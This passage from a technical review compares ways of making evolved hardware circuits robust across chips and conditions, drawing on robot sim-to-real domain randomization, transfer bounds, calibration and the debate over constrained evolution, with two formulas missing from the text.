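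A minimal simulation also prevents evolution from using physical effects the designer has not thought of. Jakobi acknowledged this and cited Thompson's evolved hardware as a beautiful example of what such effects make possible. The tone discriminator had no clock, so it probably could not have evolved in a simulation that randomly varied every delay and stray capacitance between trials, because it would have had no reliable way to measure time.

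### From camera images to a robot hand

The name "domain randomization" became common after Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (2017). They trained neural networks to locate simple shapes on a table, using only crude simulated images with random textures, lighting, camera positions and clutter. On real photographs the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training images. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

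Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. Training on images without clutter raised the error on cluttered real images from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, whereas leaving out random image noise raised it only to 1.9 cm.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead. Their simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They randomized 95 parameters, some very widely. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value. The policies then ran on a real arm:

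| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, without memory | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, without memory | 0% | 10 |
| With memory, but a fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| With memory, but no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Randomization clearly helped. The benefit of memory is less certain, because chance alone would favour the policy with memory by at least this much about 10 percent of the time. In the last two rows, leaving out a single kind of variation removed most of the benefit, even though dozens of other parameters still varied. Circuits evolved against simulated variation could have the same problem.

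Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of randomization ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each parameter starts at a single value. For the hand's physics, this value comes from measurements of the real hand. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to an edge of its current range and records how well the policy does. It widens the range at that edge if the average result is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower threshold. The policy therefore always trains on conditions it can nearly manage. Milano and Nolfi had adjusted their fault rate in a similar way for evolved circuits.

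Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on a simpler task than the cube, turning a block to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, with 50 as the maximum:

| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The real-world results come from only ten trials each, but the differences are large. The first two policies scored almost the same in simulation, so their simulated scores would not have helped in choosing between them.

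The hand-chosen ranges had worked better in the team's earlier project, after months of tuning. When the team reran that project's policy, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because domain randomization had not made it robust to the changes they had since made to the hand and its surroundings.

### How wide the ranges should be

Randomization ranges that are too narrow leave out the real robot, while ranges that are too wide can make a policy cautious. A walking robot trained for every floor from ice to rubber may take short, slow steps on an ordinary one. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with tuned ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed.

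Wide ranges also make training harder. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, the policies took longer to learn if the ranges were wider. Widening the ranges gradually was much faster. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for controlling vehicle vibrations, where a wider distribution covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

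Many recent projects vary simulation parameters over modest ranges around a well-measured model. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains racing drones with thrust, drag and inertia varied by 10 percent in either direction, mass by 5 percent, and a control delay of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without retraining. The variation is partly meant to cover differences between individual drones, which closely parallel differences between chips, and its range is similar in size to the speed differences between Whitley and colleagues' four boards.

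*GzDRL* (2026) reports a test with the same 10 percent range, in which a simulated drone balances a pendulum. Over 1,000 randomized episodes, a policy trained with randomization scored 643 on average and one trained without it scored 440. The policy trained with randomization scored 7 percent lower during training, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was more cautious, because its training conditions were harder. The comparison took place only in simulation, so it doesn't show how either policy would perform on a real drone.

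Some parameters are not worth varying. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the developers found it easier to tune a few parameters with wide ranges than many with narrower ones, and randomizing the strength of the motors' responses brought no clear benefit. The combination of parameter values also matters, as it did for Tan and colleagues' amplifiers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations can cause a policy to learn the wrong behavior.

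There is still no general rule for choosing the ranges, as Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) point out for evolved robot controllers in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*. Automatic widening is only a partial answer, because it finds the conditions a policy can handle, which may not be the conditions the policy will meet. Circuit designers have the advantage of knowing the required temperature range in advance. If a product has to work from −40 to 125 °C, gradual widening is useful mainly as a way to reach that range.

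### Bounds on the gap between simulation and reality

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a policy can lose by training only in simulation. They define the gap as the return of the best possible policy for the real world minus the return of the randomized one. Suppose there are M simulations, one of which matches the real world exactly, and training finds the policy with the best average return over all of them. For a task with H steps, the gap is then at most a constant times

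where D limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. The return itself can grow in proportion to H, so on long tasks the loss per step becomes small. This depends on memory. A policy with memory can use its early steps to work out which simulation it is in and then act accordingly. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √H unless the simulations are clearly distinguishable. If they are, the gap grows only with powers of log H.

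One step of the proof does not depend on memory and applies directly to circuits. Define a circuit's gap on a chip as the best score any circuit could get there minus its own score. Suppose the fitness test uses five chips and some circuit has a gap of at most 0.02 on each, so its gaps total at most 0.10. The circuit with the best mean score has the smallest total gap, so its total is also at most 0.10. Since no gap can be negative, that circuit's gap on any one of the five chips is at most 0.10. This guarantee covers only the chips in the test, and it weakens as their number grows.

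When parameters vary continuously, the limit also depends on how often a random draw falls close to the real-world values. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters makes such draws about 1,000 times rarer and weakens the guarantee accordingly. In practice, training with wide ranges often works far better than this worst case, as it did for Peng and colleagues, who randomized 95 parameters.

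The theory also assumes a finite set of possible actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of need this assumption, whereas most robots have continuous controls. A more serious limitation for hardware is that the theory assumes one of the simulations is correct.

### Policies that adapt to their conditions

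A robot's policy can observe the results of its actions. If a push moves the puck less than expected, the puck is probably heavy or the table rough, and a policy with memory can push harder next time. Akkaya and colleagues call this meta-learning because the trained network keeps learning about its conditions while its weights stay fixed. Even without memory, a policy can observe an error and correct it at the next step.

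A fixed circuit usually has no such information. The tone discriminator had internal feedback loops but received no signal indicating whether its output was right. The same circuit had to work on both warm and cool chips, even though the best circuit for each might be different.

An adaptive policy is therefore more like recovery and calibration than like a single circuit evolved for all conditions. It adjusts to the particular robot it controls, much as a calibrated filter has settings for its own chip. But the policy adjusts while the robot is working, without the interruption needed to re-evolve a circuit in place. The most similar circuit is the filter with a replica integrator, which also corrects itself during use.

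Methods like those used for robots could shorten calibration. A designer could simulate thousands of varied chips and train a neural network to predict good settings for each one from a few measurements. The network would then give settings for a real chip immediately, and a short search could improve them. For the clock-timing circuits, this might replace many of the roughly 1,000 tests per chip, but only if the measurements contained enough information about the chip's internal delays.

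### Many simulated robots and a few real chips

Simulation can produce many variants of a robot quickly. Peng and colleagues trained each policy on about 100 million time steps, which took 8 hours on 100 processor cores. With a new variant every 100 steps, a policy could train on up to a million simulated robots, whereas Thompson had five chips.

But all of those simulated robots lack whatever the simulator leaves out. The tone discriminator relied on some effect that was present in each of Thompson's five chips but missing from Thompson and Layzell's simulations, so simulating more random variations would not have made the circuit work.

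Akkaya and colleagues tried to account for effects missing from their simulator by letting random neural networks disturb the simulated robot hand. A circuit simulator could likewise add random offsets and leakage currents not tied to any known cause. This may protect a circuit against small effects that the simulator omits, but it can't supply a missing effect that the circuit needs to work.

The robot results are also weak evidence about differences between individual machines, because Peng and colleagues ran all 28 trials on one arm. Good evidence about one arm may be enough for a laboratory robot, but not for a circuit that a manufacturer loads into a million chips.

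### Fitting the simulator and training on the real robot

Engineers can measure the robot and correct the simulator instead of randomizing it over a wide range of possibilities. Akkaya and colleagues did both, and found that a better-calibrated model of the hand improved performance significantly. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important quantities first, then randomizing what remains uncertain.

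Real data can also set the distribution. SimOpt, the method of *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), adjusts p(ξ) until simulated runs resemble recorded real ones, and doesn't need to measure reward on the real robot. BayRn uses real rewards to choose the distribution that leads to the best results.

Something similar would be easy to try with circuits. The ring oscillators on Whitley and colleagues' four boards have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percent, which could serve as a first estimate of how much delays vary between chips. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four boards. A ring oscillator also averages out differences between neighbouring cells, so the simulator would need a separate estimate of those differences.

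Another option is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an early case in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved Khepera controllers in simulation. The controllers transferred badly, but a few more generations on the real robot made them work, just as further evolution had repaired the tone discriminator after its move. Fine-tuning fits a controller or circuit to one device, so a manufacturer would have to repeat it for every device.

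Engineers can also mix real and simulated data throughout training, as mixtrinsic evolution mixes two kinds of fitness test. *Physical AI* describes a study of a pushing task in which this worked better than training in simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning the policy after mixed training did not consistently help. If the same holds for circuits, a limited number of tests on real chips would be better spread over the whole run than saved for the end.

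## What each method gives up

Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson's first tone discriminator used a fraction of the resources a human designer would need. If such circuits are compact because they rely on physical effects that differ between chips, requiring robustness might remove the main reason for evolving them.

### The cost of robustness

Let best(e) be the highest score that any circuit can reach under operating condition e, and let r be a circuit chosen to work across the whole operational envelope. Then for every e,

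because r is itself one of the circuits that best(e) takes into account. The cost of robustness under e is the gap from the previous section, best(e) − f(r, e). A circuit chosen for many chips can therefore never beat the best circuit for any one of them on that chip.

The inequality doesn't determine how much score a robust circuit gives up. If the same circuit is best on every chip, it gives up nothing. At the other extreme, suppose each of five chips has its own circuit that scores 1.00 there and zero elsewhere, and all other circuits score 0.50 everywhere. A robust circuit then gives up half the achievable score on every chip. Most tasks probably fall in between, like the earlier example in which circuit C scored 0.21 less than A on the original chip, or the robots that walk more cautiously when trained for every kind of floor.

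Restricting evolution to digital logic can likewise lower best(e) but not raise it, because the best digital circuit is also a candidate in an unrestricted search. Adding a component that circuits can leave unused will either raise best(e) or leave it unchanged.

All this applies to the best circuits that exist, which a real search may not find. According to Gordon and Bentley, the fitness in Thompson's first run was still rising when he stopped it for lack of time. A search under varied conditions could therefore find a better circuit than a search under one condition, and varying the conditions would then appear to improve performance. Milano and Nolfi's runs with faults came close to this result, but only with far more trials.

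### A tone discriminator with an optional clock

Thompson and Layzell made a 6 MHz clock available to the evolving circuits as an optional component. They kept the task and the size of the FPGA area the same as before, but each cell could now either wait for the clock or respond immediately. They mainly wanted to study robustness, so they tested the circuits under a range of conditions from Thompson's operational envelope.

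A student presentation by Silva and Floriano (2009), *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, describes the search. It kept only one circuit at a time. At each step, the algorithm picked a random cell and changed one of its ten multiplexers, did this three times, and tested the new circuit on four FPGAs at once. If the score fell, it undid the changes. The score on each chip was

where T depends on the length of the test and P is a penalty for an output that keeps switching while the tone stays the same. The circuit's fitness was its lowest score on the four chips.

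Because this formula takes the absolute difference separately for each chip, a circuit could get a perfect score even if its output is high for 1 kHz on three chips and low for 1 kHz on the fourth. A product would need the same response on every chip, which is easy to check at the end.

Gordon and Bentley say that the evolved circuit used the clock. It also matched its digital simulation, although the rules did not require a digital design. Silva and Floriano say that it worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature.

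A clock makes this task much easier. With a 6 MHz clock, the input stays high for 300 ticks in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone and for 3,000 ticks in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone. A nine-bit counter that starts when the input goes high overflows after 512 ticks, so only the 1 kHz tone makes it overflow. Each tick lasts 167 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal to pass through dozens of gates that take a few nanoseconds each, so a chip whose gates are 6 percent slower would still count the same number of ticks. The evolved circuit may not contain a counter, but any circuit that measures time in ticks is protected from differences in gate speed in the same way.

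The circuit still differed from an ordinary digital design, because the simulation showed many transients, brief signal changes that designers normally prevent from having any effect. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that fit the digital abstraction, and so share its robustness, but that human designers don't explore. That is plausible, but a match in one simulation doesn't show that the transients are harmless. If an unclocked part of the circuit responds to them, its behaviour could still depend on gate delays. Repeating the simulation with faster and slower gates would be an easy way to find out.

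It is hard to say how much robustness added to the circuit's size. Both discriminators had 100 cells available, so the robust one fits in the same area, but it also had a clock, which makes this less impressive. The simple counter described above needs nine flip-flops, plus one to remember the overflow and one to hold the output. Each cell has a flip-flop, so a human designer could probably fit the counter and its extra gates into 100 cells. The original circuit had no time reference, so comparing the number of cells each circuit used would compare solutions to two different problems.

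The experiment also changed two things at once, adding both the clock and the tests on several chips:

| | Evolved on one chip | Evolved on several chips |
|---|---|---|
| No clock | Worse on a second chip | Robust in "four out of five cases" |
| Optional clock | Unknown | Used the clock and matched a digital simulation |

The missing experiment, evolving a circuit on one chip with a clock available, would help explain why the later run produced a digital circuit. If the new circuit also used the clock, providing a clock might be enough to make circuits digital. If it relied on the chip's peculiarities again instead, the digital result would be due to testing on several chips. The search algorithm would have to stay the same, since the original run used a population of 50 and the later one a single circuit.

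### The dispute over constrained evolution

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that many design rules exist to help human designers. People divide a complex system into parts that hardly interact so that they can work on one part at a time, and they tie the parts to a common clock to make the behaviour easier to analyse. Evolution only needs a measure of how well the whole circuit works, so it can do without either rule.

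An early experiment by Thompson supports this. Gordon and Bentley describe how he evolved, in simulation, a network of fast logic gates that oscillated at a low frequency. An algorithm that looks for separable groups of gates found no significant modules in it. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) compares robot controllers evolved with and without the usual design constraints. Without them, evolution used the hardware's additional capabilities. The paper concludes that evolution can explore designs beyond the reach of conventional methods, but calls it only a good working hypothesis that such designs are better in practice.

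Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom requires many trials. A need for robustness can increase that number further.

Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba wanted to reduce the number of trials. They thought long genotypes slowed evolution on harder problems, so they proposed evolving circuits from larger blocks, which they called function-level evolution. Thompson's 1,800-bit genotype has about 10⁵⁴² possible values. An array of 30 blocks with 12 bits per block needs only 360 bits, which have about 10¹⁰⁸ possible values. But evolution can then find only circuits that the blocks can form.

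Thompson objected that larger blocks also make each mutation a larger change. Suppose a filter's cutoff frequency is 4 percent too high, and each mutation moves it by 10 percent. The filter can't improve, because the only step in the right direction leaves it 6 percent too low. With steps of 1 percent, four improvements would correct it. In the extreme case, a mutated circuit's fitness is unrelated to its parent's, and evolution is no better than random search.

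He also doubted that a large search space is necessarily a problem. Many mutations leave fitness unchanged, so a population can drift among equally good circuits until it reaches one that a further mutation can improve. Thompson's first population kept improving in this way long after its members had become very similar. Drift helps digital circuits too, so this is not an argument against digital rules. Gordon and Bentley report that Vassilev and Miller found three-bit multipliers harder to evolve when they banned these neutral mutations.

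The evidence on block size varies by task. Sekanina's image filters are evidence for large blocks, but Gordon (2005), in *Exploiting Development to Enhance the Scalability of Hardware Evolution*, evolved circuits on a common FPGA at an unusually low level of abstraction, which let evolution use the chip more efficiently and perhaps search more effectively.

The field moved towards abstraction. In a chapter of Stepney and Adamatzky's *Inspired by Nature*, Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell write that evolved hardware still solves only small problems and seldom competes with traditional designs. Whitley and colleagues say Haddow and Tyrrell attribute the decline of low-level FPGA evolution to poor scaling and slow tests. Whitley's group thinks this overlooks a simpler reason, that Xilinx stopped making the chip everyone used.

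Both explanations are probably right. The loss of the XC6200 stopped the experiments, but when Whitley and colleagues resumed them on a modern chip, they met the same difficulties that Haddow and Tyrrell emphasise. Their 96 logic blocks have 864 configuration bits each, or 82,944 in total, which they considered far too many to search. They therefore restricted each block to one logic function with at most two inputs, taken from its eight neighbours, and switched off seven of its eight logic elements. Uploads took about as long as they had in the 1990s.

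Whitley and colleagues restricted the settings evolution could change, but the oscillator they evolved still failed on other boards. This suggests that the dispute combines two separate questions. One is how many settings evolution controls, which affects how hard the search is. The other is whether a circuit can score better by exploiting a chip's peculiarities, which affects whether it works on other chips. Whitley and colleagues' restrictions still let evolution exploit those peculiarities. Thompson and Layzell let evolution change about 1,000 multiplexers, but a circuit gained little from a peculiarity unless all four chips shared it.

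Whitley and colleagues also argue that abstracting away manufacturing differences is wasteful, because evolution might use them. Their example is the clock-timing adjustment described earlier. It supports calibrating each chip well, but not unconstrained evolution, because the adjusted chips were still digital and their logic was the same. Evolving a new circuit for every chip would also take far too long for most products. At two weeks per run, a thousand chips would occupy one test set-up for 38 years.

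Evolution can also produce unusual designs whose advantages come from their structure, which a manufacturer can copy, rather than from the peculiarities of a particular device. Haddow and Tyrrell describe a crooked wire antenna that a genetic algorithm designed using a standard electromagnetic simulator. The genotype was a small program for placing and branching wires. The antenna looked quite unlike a conventional one, exceeded its requirements, and went into space in 2006. Miller and colleagues also used simulation to evolve two- and three-bit multipliers, which are much more compact than traditional designs, according to Gordon and Bentley.

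Making an evolved circuit robust removes only some of the benefits of evolution. A digital multiplier can keep its compact structure on every chip, but a circuit that stores time as charge on an unidentified capacitance could lose much more. Digital circuits also tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation.

### The methods compared

The figures in the table come from the experiments described in earlier sections. M means measured, C means calculated or following directly from how the method works, and U means unknown.

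| Method | Performance lost | Area added | Test time added | Needed during operation | Physical effects still usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on several chips, temperatures and voltages | U | U | None with one board per condition; with one board, n conditions take n times as long (C) | Nothing extra (C) | Effects that work under all the tested conditions (C) |
| Testing on a chip and in a simulator | U | U | About 240 times as long as on the chip alone, for the bell-curve task (C) | Nothing extra (C) | Effects present in both (C) |
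| Simulated manufacturing variation | U | U | 50 times as many simulations with 50 draws (C) | Nothing extra (C) | Modelled effects that tolerate the variation (C) |
| Digital rules | U | About half of each block in a virtual filter array (C) | None (C) | Temperature, voltage and clock within their limits (C) | Only those that produce valid logic levels in time (C) |
| Noise and faults in the fitness test | 40% of the peak score, for filters that tolerate short circuits (M) | Almost none, for the same filters (M) | Two to three times as many simulations (M) | Nothing extra (C) | Effects that tolerate the disturbances or escape them (C) |
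| Keeping the population as a source of spares | U | 1.6 kilobytes of memory for 200 XNOR circuits (C) | None before a fault (C) | Fault detection, tests and sometimes more evolution (C) | All (C) |
| Re-evolving in place | 7.8 dB less separation between tones, for the filter at 230 °C compared with 27 °C (M) | U | About 20 seconds per recovery (M) | A processor, converters, stable references and a pause in service (C) | All those on the chip at the time (C) |
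| Calibrating each chip | U | 4%, for the clock-delay circuits (M) | About 1 second per chip (C) | Stored settings, and recalibration if they drift (C) | Differences that the adjustable elements can correct or use (C) |

Some entries are unknown despite encouraging results, because those results come from a different comparison than the one needed here. Hilder's cells, for example, were faster than the original human designs, but measuring what they gave up for robustness requires comparing them with cells evolved without variation. The two calibrated products also performed well against conventional ones, but this table covers what they lost relative to the best possible circuit for each chip.

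The measured 40 percent loss depends on how the filter's score is defined. The 7.8-decibel loss includes any loss that no circuit could avoid on a hot chip, so the search may have caused only part of it.

Area is also uncertain because some methods need spare parts. Haddow and Tyrrell describe a 4-bit digital-to-analogue converter on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's FPTA-2, with 12 cells set aside for evolution. After two cells failed, evolution restored the converter in 30 generations. Twelve cells were enough for that fault, but fewer might have been enough too. *Towards Smaller Single-point Failure-resilient Analog Circuits by Use of a Genetic Algorithm* (Rojec, 2023) addresses size directly. It evolves arctangent circuits that keep working if any one diode or resistor fails open or is removed.

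Four iCE40 boards would be enough for a first direct measurement of how much accuracy oscillators lose when they are evolved to work across chips. An experimenter could do ten separate runs on each board, each with 50 circuits and 100 generations. Ten more runs of the same size would test every circuit on all four boards and rank it by its largest frequency error. With the boards working in parallel, a round would consist of either one separate run on each board or one run using all four. At 3.5 seconds per upload and one second per measurement, each round would take about 6.25 hours, and all 20 would take 125 hours. The difference in average frequency error between the two groups on each board would show the accuracy lost for that task and amount of searching. Repeating both sets of runs with an optional clock would take another five days, and would also show whether circuits evolved for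 only one chip use the clock.
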